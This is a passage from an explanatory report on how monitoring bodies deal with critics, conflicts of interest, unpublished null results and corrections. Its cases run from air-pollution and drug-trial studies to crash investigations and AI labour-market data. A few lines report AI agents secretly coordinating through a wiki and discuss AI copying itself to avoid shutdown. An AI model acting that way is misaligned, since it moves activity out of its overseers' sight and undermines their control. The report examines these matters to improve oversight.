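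Some of the criticism was scientific. Researchers had argued that the studies might not have allowed enough for smoking or lack of exercise, and that a few years of pollution readings couldn't represent a lifetime's exposure.

As a compromise, Harvard asked the Health Effects Institute, which the EPA and the motor industry fund equally, to organise a reanalysis. The Cancer Society offered its data too. The institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study* (2000) describes how it chose the people involved. Its board appointed nine scientists to oversee the work. It ruled out anyone who had worked on the studies, but did not automatically reject people who had taken a public position on the new limits. Two of the nine, Suresh Moolgavkar and Sverre Vedal, had published criticisms of this kind of evidence. The panel then picked a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa from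 the 13 that applied, after checking for ties to Harvard and for work that promoted a position on the limits.

Krewski's team had to keep the data in a secure computing facility, get the original researchers' written consent before sharing them with anyone else, and return or dispose of every copy at the end. Industry, government and environmental experts on an advisory board could comment on the plan but did not handle the data. The original researchers could explain their files and publish a reply in the final report, but they took no part in the reanalysis. A separate panel reviewed the results.

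The team first repeated the original calculations and got almost the same answers, 28% instead of 26% for the six cities and 18% instead of 17% for the Cancer Society's study. An audit found some mistakes. For example, the Harvard researchers had left out some follow-up records, including records of 14 deaths. Correcting the mistakes made no material difference. The auditors couldn't check the Cancer Society study's air readings, so the team built a new set from historical records and got essentially the same result.

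The team then tried many other ways of analysing the data. The link between fine particles and deaths remained, but it shrank when the team allowed for similarities between neighbouring cities, and again when it included sulphur dioxide, another pollutant, which was itself linked to deaths. The link with fine particles also appeared stronger among people who had not finished high school. Critics who suspected that the original studies had left out something important were therefore partly right. The reviewers added that no single study of this kind can establish that pollution causes deaths.

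Some critics welcomed the process but were not satisfied by it. John Graham, a Harvard risk analyst who had criticised the law behind the EPA's limits, applauded the decision to give the institute the data, but in 2012 he still wanted Harvard to make them public. California Healthline's *EPA Study Review Links Soot to Early Deaths* reported in April 2001, nine months after the reanalysis came out, that trade groups were again demanding a review of raw data. A month later, the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Debate over Clean Air* (2001) announced a study that questioned the need for any fine-particle standard.

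The dispute returned to Congress in 2013, when the House Science Committee announced its first subpoena in 21 years, for the same data (*Committee Investigation into EPA's Secret Science*). The committee's Democrats objected that Harvard and the Cancer Society, not the EPA, held the full data (*Ranking Member Johnson Expresses Serious Concerns over EPA Subpoena*). The Republican chairman, Lamar Smith, replied in a letter complaining that "only a select few" could analyse the data (House Science Committee, 2013). In 2020 the EPA's scientific advisers still disagreed about whether to tighten the limit, and those against it cited "substantial uncertainty" about the link with deaths, according to a court ruling on FindLaw. The court has since upheld the tighter limit the agency adopted in 2024 (Earthjustice, *Court Upholds Life-Saving National Soot Air Quality Standard*).

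The reanalysis largely removed the suspicion that Harvard had hidden bad data or miscalculated. It could not settle whether pollution was the cause, and it did not change how much the limits would cost. The institute's balanced funding may also have reassured fewer opponents than it seems. Its industry money came from 28 companies that made or sold vehicles and engines, not from opponents such as the US Chamber of Commerce, power companies and steelmakers.

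### Manufacturers in crash investigations

Interested parties can also help establish facts without judging what those facts mean. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has about 400 employees for roughly 2,500 accidents and incidents a year. The NTSB's *The Party System* explains that the board therefore draws on the expertise of the companies involved. After a plane crash, it may name the manufacturer and the airline as "parties" to the investigation. The board decides whom to admit, except that the law guarantees the Federal Aviation Administration a place.

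The NTSB's *Certification of Party Representative*, which participants in an investigation must sign, forbids them to withhold any relevant information. Participants must have useful technical knowledge and can't be lawyers, insurers or representatives of people claiming damages. Company engineers work in groups, each led by an NTSB investigator. Every member signs the group's notes and writes any remaining objections on them. The investigator then drafts a factual report and asks the parties to check it, but doesn't need their agreement.

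The companies take no part in the next stage, when NTSB staff analyse the facts and write the report. A company may submit its own account of the cause, which the board makes public. The board members then discuss the final report at a public meeting where the parties cannot speak to them. A manufacturer can therefore correct an error about how a valve works but cannot vote on whether the valve caused the crash.

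Facts and analysis are not completely separate, because a manufacturer's engineers may know better than anyone which part to examine and could steer the investigators elsewhere. Victims' lawyers would have a reason to look for a manufacturer's mistakes, but the rules exclude them from the groups, although pilots' unions often have a place. *Safety in the Skies*, a RAND review of the system (Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues, 2000), concluded that the system works well in most circumstances, despite conflicts of interest that could damage an investigation or appear to.

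The NTSB can punish a party that breaks the rules. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 Max 9 in flight, and that June a Boeing executive gave reporters unpublished information about the investigation and suggested possible causes. The NTSB's *Boeing Sanctioned for Sharing Non-Public Investigative Information With Media* (2024) announced that Boeing would remain a party but would no longer see the information investigators were producing or be allowed to question other participants at an August hearing. In a letter to Boeing, the NTSB also objected that the company's chief engineer had said a separate incident, still under investigation, had "nothing to do with design or manufacturing".

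The NTSB could shut Boeing out because it could still subpoena any records it needed. A monitoring body that relies on a developer's goodwill would probably lose its data if it did the same. It could still divide the work as the NTSB does. For instance, a developer's engineers could point out that a log entry came from an internal test, and leave the monitor to decide whether the remaining entries showed a problem.

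### Designing a study with an opponent

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design and run a study together. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who promoted the method, used it in a dispute with Ralph Hertwig. People often judge that two things are more likely to be true together than one of them is alone, which is impossible. Kahneman thought this was an error of reasoning, while Hertwig thought people might be understanding the word "and" differently from the experimenters. *Adversarial Collaboration*, a page on the forum LessWrong, describes the procedure they developed with Barbara Mellers, who acted as arbiter. Clark (2022), a psychologist who organises such projects, recommends similar rules. Together they amount to five steps:

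1. Agree on a question that a study can answer, and on a method that both sides consider fair.
2. Before seeing any data, write down what each side expects and which results would change its mind.
3. Appoint an arbiter whom both sides trust to settle disputes along the way.
4. Run the study, and publish it whatever the result.
5. Let each side publish its dissent where the two still disagree about what the result means.

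The second step is like setting an alarm threshold in advance, except that each side commits to changing its opinion if the result goes against it. People often break that commitment. In his lecture *Adversarial Collaboration*, Kahneman recalled a dispute in which no one changed their mind, and asked why people who accept a test as fair "see so much more when the result is known". His explanation was that people easily work out what a theory predicts, but look for a complication that might rescue the theory only after the prediction fails.

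*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) reports the experiences of 29 researchers who had taken part in 13 adversarial collaborations. About 34% said that somebody's beliefs had changed, 24% said that nobody's had, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Nobody thought the results had favoured the other side. Even so, most rated the work better than their other research, and 27 of the 29 would consider doing it again.

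The arbiters' observations are the best evidence that the method improves accuracy. They could see what each team would have done alone, and thought different teams could have reached confident and contradictory conclusions. One arbiter analysed the data without knowing which participants had been in which condition, so that she couldn't favour either side. But Tetlock and Clark are leading advocates of the method, and Isch and colleagues heard only from researchers whose projects had succeeded or nearly had. They didn't survey readers, so the results don't show whether the public finds such studies more believable.

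Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *An Adversarial Collaboration on the Rigidity-of-the-Right, Rigidity-of-Extremes, or Symmetry*, tested 6,181 Americans to find out whether conservatives, people at both political extremes or no group in particular are slowest to revise their beliefs when they see evidence. The question matters to anyone trying to persuade factions. The paper's subtitle is "The answer depends on the question", a description that also fits many other adversarial collaborations.

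### People worried and unworried about AI

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried the method on AI risk with 11 people who were worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were not. The project found the worried participants, who were experts, through the effective altruism community and staff at its funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with exceptional records in forecasting competitions. Over eight weeks both groups read, debated and looked for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would do most to change their minds.

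The worried and sceptical participants' views on AI risk hardly converged. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the median worried participant's estimate of the risk fell from 25% to 20%, while the median sceptic's rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants who changed their estimates did not attribute the change to the arguments they had heard.

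Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding explains little of this. The groups disagreed more about the distant future and what counts as a good argument than about the next few years. The institute expected one of the best cruxes to close the gap between a typical pair by only 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the world by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. When asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of severe harms, the groups gave much closer estimates, 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics.

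One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics said a real demonstration would persuade them more than theory had. If no such finding came by 2030, the worried group would become less worried. This suggests that monitoring can influence people whom debate does not, provided both sides agree beforehand on what would count. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement asked whether a model would only have to restart copies of itself or would have to break into secure private computing clusters, which would be much harder. The later Hugging Face incident looks relevant, but people could argue about whether it meets the definition.

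A September 2025 follow-up to the institute's earlier forecasting tournament found that superforecasters had given only a 9.7% chance to AI test results that then occurred, according to the You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The experts had also underestimated progress. This weakens the sceptics' assumption that change will be slow, but it affects their doubts about extinction much less directly, because those also depend on what goals AI systems would have and how society would respond.

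Two other opposed groups took on a more modest task in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo and others who had forecast rapid upheaval joined two writers who expect AI to spread gradually, like earlier technologies. They wrote down what they already agreed on, without trying to agree on a forecast. A monitoring body could begin the same way, since opponents who disagree about 2100 may still agree on which of this year's incidents deserve investigation.

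### When critics want delay

Inviting critics to review work also gives them a chance to obstruct it. In January 1954 American cigarette companies placed an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers that promised to support research into smoking and health. The research body they set up helped them argue for decades that the question was still open. In 1969 someone at Brown & Williamson, one of the companies, described the strategy in an internal memo: "Doubt is our product." In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the major companies had conspired to deceive the public about the dangers of smoking.

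Critics who want delay benefit as long as the argument continues, even if they never show that a finding is wrong. *Prevailing winds* mentions a mining industry group that spent years asking courts and Congress for the data from a study of diesel exhaust and lung cancer, and for help delaying its publication. The study came out 20 years after it began.

An honest critic might make the same request for data as a hostile one. Ware, who had feared that a hostile group would go through Harvard's files, later supported the principle behind the 1999 Shelby Amendment, which opened data from federally funded university research to freedom-of-information requests. Since a monitor can't reliably tell honest critics from hostile ones, it needs rules about their conduct.

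Deadlines limit what a critic can gain by stalling. President Clinton approved the fine-particle limits in 1997, while the three-year Six Cities reanalysis was still under way. An AI monitor could likewise publish its finding on a fixed date, marked as under review, and revise it later if the critics are right. The deadline has to leave enough time for critics without a large staff, or only the developers will be able to meet it. A monitor could also pay independent critics for their time.

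Critics should disclose as much as the monitor does. Dockery objected that the Shelby Amendment did not cover privately funded studies, so a company could examine a university's data without revealing its own. Critics can also report results selectively as easily as a monitor can. Suppose a harm is real, and any reasonable reanalysis has an 80% chance of confirming it. A critic who tries five reanalyses with unrelated errors has a 67% chance of getting at least one that doesn't, and could publish only that one. Critics should therefore register their analyses, report all of them and name their funders.

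Critics should not be able to veto a monitor's findings. The NTSB lets Boeing publish its own theory of a crash but does not wait for Boeing to accept the board's theory. A monitor could do the same by printing a critic's dissent next to the monitor's reply.

### Testing a claim about AI agents

An adversarial collaboration could usefully examine the reported tens of thousands of incidents involving AI agents, most of which are not known to have caused real-world harm. Someone who shares the Foundation for Freedom Online's suspicions might think the total includes trivial errors because someone wanted to frighten people, while someone who shares Gyges's suspicions might think developers rarely look for the damage.

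The two sides could start by narrowing the question from "incidents" to the share of recorded incidents in which someone outside the developer had to repair damage within three months. The person who suspects exaggeration might agree that a share of 10% or more would show a serious problem, and the person who suspects leniency might agree that 1% or less would show that most of the incidents were trivial. If the main supporters of a view refuse to take part, Isch and colleagues suggest recruiting less prominent people who share it, though they may have less influence with their own side.

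The opponents could choose an arbiter by crossing names off a shared list, as in commercial arbitration. The arbiter would draw 1,000 records at random and hide the developers' names. One reviewer from each side would judge every record. Like parties in a crash investigation, developers would hand over the full logs and could point out, for example, that a customer had authorised an agent to delete a file, but they would not classify the records. Everyone would disclose their funding and agree to a publication date that would hold even if one side withdrew.

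Suppose both reviewers find damage in 40 records and only one finds it in another 90. The report should give both figures, 4% and 13%, because the gap shows how much of the dispute is about definitions. If the arbiter then accepts 20 of the disputed records, the estimate is 6%, with a sampling error of about 1.5 points either way. Neither side would have to change its mind under the thresholds it had set, but they could no longer plausibly argue that nearly all the incidents were trivial or that most were harmful.

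The person who suspects leniency could still object that developers never recorded the worst incidents. The reviewers could test this by collecting complaints directly from businesses that use the agents and checking how many appear in the developers' records.

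## Publishing null results, corrections and limits

Critics can check only the studies they know about. A monitor that publishes three sound studies and leaves seven others unpublished could pass every review and still mislead its readers. The damage can be measured most clearly in medicine, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) holds a fuller set of results than the journals do.

### Antidepressant trials in the files and in the journals

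A company that wants the FDA to approve a drug must give the agency the results of all its mid-stage and late-stage trials, including the failures. The psychiatrist Erick Turner and his colleagues used the agency's files for *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), which covered 74 trials of 12 drugs. The agency considered 38 of the trials positive and 36 negative or questionable. Journals published 37 of the 38 positive trials. Of the rest, 22 never appeared, 11 appeared in a form that Turner's team thought conveyed success, and three appeared as negative or questionable.

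A doctor who read every published trial would have seen 48 apparent successes out of 51, or 94%. In the agency's files, 51% of trials were successes. The drugs' average effect also looked 32% larger in the journals than in the files. This gap could arise without invented data if companies or journals left trials out, or if papers opened with whichever outcome looked best. Turner's team could not tell whether the companies had failed to submit their bad results or the journals had turned them down.

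Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison, under the same title, with 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. By their count, the share of negative trials that journals reported faithfully had risen from 11% to 47%. Between the two groups of drugs, journals had begun to require public registration of trials, and Congress had required companies to report results. The improvement may have other causes, since the newer trials were also about three times as large, and large trials are harder to ignore. But the trials of one drug, vilazodone, suggest that registration helped. Its two successful trials were publicly registered and published, while its five failed trials were neither. The failed trials may, however, have begun before registration was normal.

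Reporting bias also occurs outside antidepressant research. *Reporting bias in medical research*, a review, collected examples from 40 medical conditions, though such a collection cannot show how common the bias is.

### What developers and watchdogs leave out

There is no equivalent of the FDA's files for checking what AI developers say. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI stayed quiet for weeks before acknowledging, in September 2026, that its AI agents had used a German wiki to coordinate. Outside researchers had published the story first. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* explains that the European code of practice OpenAI had signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but that the incident did not clearly fit either category.

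Later that month, OpenAI disclosed six incidents along with a voluntary scheme for future disclosures, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Readers would learn more from the six if they knew how many cases the company had considered. Disclosing six of seven would suggest candour, but if there were 200, readers would mainly want to know how the company chose the six. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, argues that disclosure must be mandatory rather than left to developers.

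A watchdog can mislead in the opposite direction by publishing only its alarming results. Suppose it examines 40 AI products, 10 of which cause harm, and misjudges 10% of the harmful products and 10% of the harmless ones. It will have 12 alarming results, nine correct and three mistaken, and 28 reassuring ones. If it publishes only the 12, the public will see only findings of harm, although three-quarters of the products cause none. Withholding the other results doesn't make each alarm less reliable, but readers cannot distinguish a product that passed from one that nobody tested, and they will probably overestimate how common harm is. No outsider can measure how often real watchdogs do this, because none has a full list of their studies.

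### What a null result has to state

A report of no dangerous answers means little unless the monitor also says how many conversations it searched, how it chose them and how large a problem it could have missed.

Suppose the monitor drew 10,000 conversations at random and found no dangerous ones. If a share p of all conversations is dangerous, the chance of drawing 10,000 safe ones is (1 − p)^10,000. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, because at any higher rate a sample of this size would include at least one dangerous conversation more than 95% of the time. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so the limit is about 3/10,000, or 0.03%. This is an example of the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper limit at roughly 3/n when n observations contain no events.

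At a rate of 0.03%, a billion conversations would include 300,000 dangerous ones. The true number might also be zero, and the sample is consistent with both. The table shows how the limit changes with sample size, and how likely each sample is to contain at least one case if the true rate is one in 100,000.

| Conversations sampled, with none dangerous | 95% upper limit | Cases this would allow in a billion | Chance of finding any if the rate is 1 in 100,000 |
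|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 million | 1% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30,000 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 3,000 | Over 99% |

The rule assumes the monitor recognises every dangerous conversation. If its classifier catches only half, the limit for 10,000 conversations doubles to 0.06%. The rule also assumes independent observations. If the 10,000 conversations came from 500 people, and dangerous conversations are concentrated among a few of them, the sample may give little more information than 500 independent observations, which would put the limit near 0.6%. If the developer picked the conversations, the rule does not apply.

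When a monitor is looking for a change, such as a rise in unemployment, the equivalent of the upper limit is the smallest change it could reliably have detected. Suppose a survey reaches 2,000 recent graduates each year, and 6% are unemployed. A conventional test would miss a rise to 7% about three times in four, so the monitor would probably report "no significant increase" whether or not that rise had happened.

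The AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends a confidence interval for almost every evaluation. In its example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% interval of 74% to 89%. An interval also shows how precise a null result is. An estimated change of zero is reassuring if the range is −0.2 to +0.2 points, but a range of −3 to +3 points mostly shows that the study was too small.

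People often misread "no evidence of harm" as "evidence of no harm" because the phrase leaves out how much the monitor searched. A monitor could truthfully use it after searching a million conversations, 30 or none. "Fewer than three in 10,000, with 95% confidence" is clumsier but harder to misread.

### Null results about jobs

The best-known null results about AI concern employment. In October 2025 the Budget Lab at Yale, a non-partisan policy research centre, reported no discernible disruption to the broader American labour market in the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch. Its researchers reasoned in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* that if AI were automating jobs at scale, fewer people would work in the occupations most at risk, but they found a broadly stable market. In its analysis of 14 October 2026, the Lab again found no connection between its measures of AI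 use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result from different data in *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)*, which combines unemployment insurance claims with measures of each occupation's exposure to AI. They found no statewide surge in claims from exposed occupations through May 2026. But claims from college-educated workers in exposed jobs rose after ChatGPT's release and stayed high, as did claims from exposed workers in the San Francisco Bay Area and in technology sectors. Quoting only the statewide finding would be accurate but misleading. The rises in particular groups also call for some caution, because a team that examines enough groups is likely to find a rise in one of them by chance.

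Insurance claims also leave out people who were never hired. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a group co-founded by a former commerce secretary, estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that the researchers attribute the gap to a lack of hiring rather than to layoffs. The researchers add that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may account for part of the gap.

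Young workers are the most likely to suffer from slower hiring. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used payroll records from ADP, the largest American payroll software company. It found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by 16% in relative terms, while employment of experienced workers had held steady.

Two papers from September 2026 seem to contradict each other. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that new graduates with the most exposed degrees had initial employment 5 percentage points lower and earnings 13% lower, partly because they had moved into worse-paid sectors. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment that summer, compared with older graduates or with young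 people without degrees, even after counting people who wanted a job but did not meet the official definition of unemployed.

Both can be right. A computing graduate who takes a job in a shop is employed, so the loss does not appear in the unemployment rate. Averaging across all graduates also makes an effect look smaller. If a fifth of graduates had the most exposed degrees, a five-point fall in their employment rate would lower the rate for all graduates by only one point, which a modest-sized survey would usually miss.

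AI can have clear effects inside firms even when studies find a null result for the whole economy. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) found that the businesses most exposed to AI replaced each dollar of labour with about three cents of AI spending, but cautions that this does not establish the effect on total employment, because demand for other workers could grow faster. On present evidence, AI has not caused a wave of layoffs, though it may well have made it harder for some young people to start a career.

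News coverage shows that the same null result can be read in very different ways. Axios' *The jobs crisis is bigger than AI* (2025) reported that AI had not reshaped the job market yet, "for all the hype". A year later, Lichtenberg's *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (2026) reported that Goldman Sachs considered the wave merely delayed. Both readings fit the data, which cover the past. But a forecaster who calls a null result a delay should name a date by which the effect should appear.

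### Developers' reports on their own users

Developers know more about how people use AI at work than any survey shows, and they decide how much of it to publish. OpenAI's economists have reported that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day. They have also estimated that only 18% of American jobs face a relatively higher risk of elimination in the near term, according to Morningstar's *Even OpenAI's top economist thinks the AI job apocalypse is overstated*.

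Both figures may be correct, but OpenAI reportedly kept less favourable ones unpublished. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* summarises a WIRED investigation which found OpenAI "more guarded" about publishing negative economic findings. At least two employees reportedly quit over this. One was Tom Cunningham, who is now at METR. He wrote in a parting message that the economic research team was more or less acting as the company's advocacy arm. The team's head reports to the executive in charge of global affairs.

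These are allegations from people in a dispute with their employer, and nobody has published the missing studies. Miles Brundage, who left earlier, also complained of constraints on publishing but gave a less sinister explanation. He said OpenAI had become so prominent, and reviewed its output from so many angles, that it was hard for him to publish on the topics he cared about. Cautious reviewers who each remove one awkward finding could produce the same distortion as a policy of suppression.

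In June 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced an Economic Research Exchange, through which selected outside economists study AI's effects using its tools and data. The projects have agreed milestones and "review processes", but OpenAI does not promise in the announcement that researchers can publish whatever they find. It does list the researchers it selected. Outsiders can use this list as the start of a register, counting in two years how many of the projects produced a paper and asking about the rest.

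### Rules that make silence visible

A monitoring body could go further and keep a public list of every study it begins. Each entry would give the question, the start date and the current status, including "abandoned" with a reason. Turner could expose the missing trials only because a complete list of trials existed. The entry has to appear before the results do, or the monitor could leave out studies it regrets. For incidents, the list would include every case the monitor opened, even those that fitted no legal category, so it would have covered the German wiki.

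Announcing release dates in advance prevents a monitor from timing its results to suit itself. Otherwise a developer could hold a bad result until after a share sale, and a watchdog could save an alarming one for the week of a budget vote. Official statisticians have long worked this way. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, for example, published its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026) on a website with a public release calendar and an errata page. California's tracker has a release schedule, monthly updates and data that anyone can download. Its September 2026 update showed a small monthly rise in claims from exposed occupations, within the usual range. Routine updates like this are useful because readers who have seen several can recognise an unusual one. Revelio Labs, which sells workforce data, promises to update the same metrics each month in its *AI Labor Market Tracker*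 (2026), so readers would notice if it replaced a dull measure with a more striking one.

The monitor should commit to publishing its results, whatever they are, preferably in its contracts with funders and developers, so that nobody can ask for an exception later. It does not need to wait for a journal, because a four-page note on its own website would be enough for most null results. Journal editors' lack of interest would then be no excuse for not publishing.

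A correction log records what was wrong, who noticed, when the monitor fixed it, and whether the conclusion changed. It should show the old figure beside the new one. Working papers change often. Stanford's site lists a version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* revised on 12 August 2026, so anyone who quotes the 16% decline should say it comes from the November 2025 version. Over time, the log also provides evidence about whether the monitor is biased. If its mistakes were equally likely to overstate or understate a finding, the chance that ten corrections in a row would all soften the original findings would be about one in a thousand. But critics check alarming reports more closely than dull ones, so even an honest monitor should expect some imbalance.

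Some secrecy is justified. The AAIMES Network advises evaluators to withhold material that could help someone build a weapon or defeat a model's safeguards. It also advises them to withhold test questions that developers could train on. It says that trusted bodies such as governments may see more than the public, and that developers need the details to fix a fault. These reasons mostly justify withholding methods, and seldom results. A monitor can report that it got past a chatbot's safeguards in four attempts out of ten without describing how. For each omission, it should state the reason, who has seen the full version and when it will reconsider. If a developer can demand cuts, as OpenAI can with its embedded assessors, the monitor should also state which cuts the developer requested.

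### Reassuring findings from monitors accused of alarmism

Monitors suspected of exaggeration have sometimes published evidence against their own concerns. In 2025 METR ran a randomised experiment with 16 experienced open-source programmers, who took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI tools, though they believed the tools had made them faster. The result was reassuring to METR, which worries about AI speeding up AI research, and METR published it prominently. In early 2026 it reported that newer tools probably did speed programmers up, and that its follow-up data had become unreliable, partly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI.

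Anthropic is a similar case. Its chief executive predicted in 2025 that AI could eliminate about half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Yet the company published interviews in which its business customers reported reduced hiring but few layoffs.

There is little sign that METR's experiment persuaded its critics, although findings against a monitor's perceived interest ought to do so. People who doubt AI's usefulness quoted the experiment widely, but in 2026 the Foundation for Freedom Online still counted METR among those who profit from fear. One reason may be that the experiment measured productivity, while the Foundation's complaint is about danger. A register showing how many of METR's studies of dangerous behaviour had found none would be a better test, but nobody has run a survey or experiment to see whether such a record would win over its critics.

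### When people use a null result as a reason to do nothing

Some people who worry about AI would prefer monitors to be careful with reassuring results, because opponents of regulation will quote them and drop the caveats. This fear is reasonable because many harms build up slowly, and a government that waits for a significant effect in national statistics may act only after a great many people have been harmed. Tobacco companies defended their business for decades by claiming that nobody had proved smoking was harmful.

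But a monitor that withheld null results for this reason would be doing what its critics accuse it of. Its readers would be misled, like the doctors who saw 94% success in the journals, and once they found out, they would have reason to discount its alarms too. The monitor would also hide information that people worried about AI need. A state government, for instance, could learn from California's figures that help for college-educated workers and the Bay Area is more urgent than a programme for every exposed worker in the state.

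A null result also does not settle what to do. If a cheap safeguard prevents dangerous answers, the possibility of 300,000 cases may justify it even when the sample contained none. An expensive safeguard would need stronger evidence. Gene Sperling, who advised three presidents on the economy, wants to use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in care, education and public services, according to Irwin and Brown. His case depends partly on what AI may do in future, so last year's employment figures cannot refute it.

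Monitors can make null results harder to misuse by stating the upper limit on the effect in the headline sentence instead of an appendix, and by giving the date of the next release. Some politicians will still quote only "no effect", but their opponents can then point to the limit in the same sentence. They could not do so if the monitor had not published the study.

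## What happened when established monitors were attacked

A monitor with good rules on money, appointments and publication may still have to defend itself against people who can change those rules. Since 2009, critics or governments have challenged the motives of the World Health Organization (WHO), the US system for tracking vaccine safety, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics and the government institutes that test AI.

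### The WHO and the 2009 pandemic

On 11 June 2009 the WHO declared that a new strain of influenza, H1N1 or "swine flu", had caused a pandemic. Its director general, Margaret Chan, had consulted an emergency committee of outside experts. Several governments had contracts that committed them to buy vaccine once the WHO declared a pandemic, so the declaration was worth a great deal to manufacturers. The illness turned out milder than many people had feared, and governments were left with millions of unused doses.

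A year later, *WHO and the pandemic flu "conspiracies"* (Cohen and Carter, 2010) examined links between the WHO's advisers and drug companies. *Conflicts of interest and pandemic flu*, an editorial on the findings in the same journal, said that the expert who wrote the WHO's guidance on antiviral drugs was being paid at the time by Roche, which makes the antiviral Tamiflu. A committee of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of European states, also complained of wasted public money, according to CIDRAP's *BMJ, European group criticize WHO pandemic actions*. The WHO denied that companies had influenced it and said it had proper procedures for managing conflicts of interest.

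Outsiders could not check the emergency committee's members for ties to industry, because the WHO kept 15 of the 16 names secret. Intellectual Property Watch's *Possible WHO Industry Conflict on Pandemic Flu Under Investigation* (2010) reports that the chair, John Mackenzie, the only member named, said the secrecy was meant to keep the drug industry from influencing the others. Secrecy was a reasonable way to prevent lobbying, but it would not have stopped a company from influencing a member it already employed as a consultant.

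After the pandemic ended in August 2010, the WHO published the names and interests of the committee's members, some of whom had ties to industry. One member, the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson, told the trade publication Scrip that the ties were irrelevant because the committee had advised on how the disease was spreading and never on drugs or vaccines (*WHO reveals H1N1 committee's links with big pharma*). He agreed that members with current interests should have left the room if the committee had discussed particular products. But the contracts depended on the declaration, not on any advice about vaccines, which weakens his argument.

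The WHO had meanwhile commissioned an outside review, led by Harvey Fineberg of the US Institute of Medicine. Critics doubted its independence too, because 13 of the 29 reviewers belonged to the expert network for the International Health Regulations, the rules under which the WHO had managed the pandemic. The reviewers "found no evidence of malfeasance", according to CIDRAP's *Pandemic review committee defends WHO response*, but they found shortcomings. In their final report, *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011), they accepted the reason for the secrecy but thought the secrecy had fed suspicion. The WHO's member states adopted the report in May 2011, according to the EU's disease agency, ECDC.

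The WHO had therefore been secretive, as its critics charged, but as far as the reviewers could tell, it had not been corrupt. The secrecy was easy to fix, and the WHO has named the members of later emergency committees. The effect on trust is harder to establish. In France, about 60% of the people offered a free seasonal flu vaccine by the health system took it in the winter of 2009–10, and about 52% did a year later. But the French had also quarrelled over their own government's huge vaccine order, so the whole drop can't be blamed on the WHO.

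In 2020 critics accused the WHO of being too slow to raise the alarm over COVID-19, the opposite of the earlier complaint. Publishing its advisers' names did not protect it from that charge. In January 2025 the Trump administration announced that the United States would leave the organisation.

### Vaccine safety in the United States

*How Does the Federal Government Monitor Vaccine Safety?* (2025), from the non-profit health research organisation KFF, describes several systems that American officials use to track vaccine side effects. The best known, the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), accepts unverified reports from anyone. It received 40,000 to 50,000 a year before 2020 and more than a million in 2021. The Vaccine Safety Datalink uses the medical records of about 15 million people, which 11 health care organisations keep on their own servers. Earlier, this report used the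 Datalink's weekly statistical checks as a model for chatbots. A separate body, the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), weighs the evidence on safety and benefit and recommends who should get which vaccine.

Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, became health secretary in February 2025. That June he dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), which he called a "rubber stamp for industry profit-taking agendas", according to California Insider's *Judge Blocks Appointees to RFK Jr.'s Vaccine Panel*. He also told senators of "allegations of fraud" and missing information at the Vaccine Safety Datalink. KFF found no evidence for these allegations.

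Kennedy had claimed that 97% of ACIP's members had conflicts of interest. The number seems to come from a 2009 inspector general's report, which found at least one omission on 97% of the disclosure forms filed by advisers to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). An omission is not a conflict, though it suggests that nobody was checking the forms carefully. The CDC had largely solved the problem of conflicts by the time Kennedy attacked it. Genevieve Pham-Kanter, who also studied the drug advisory committees, found with her colleagues that the share of ACIP members who reported a conflict fell from 43% in 2000 to 5% in 2024.

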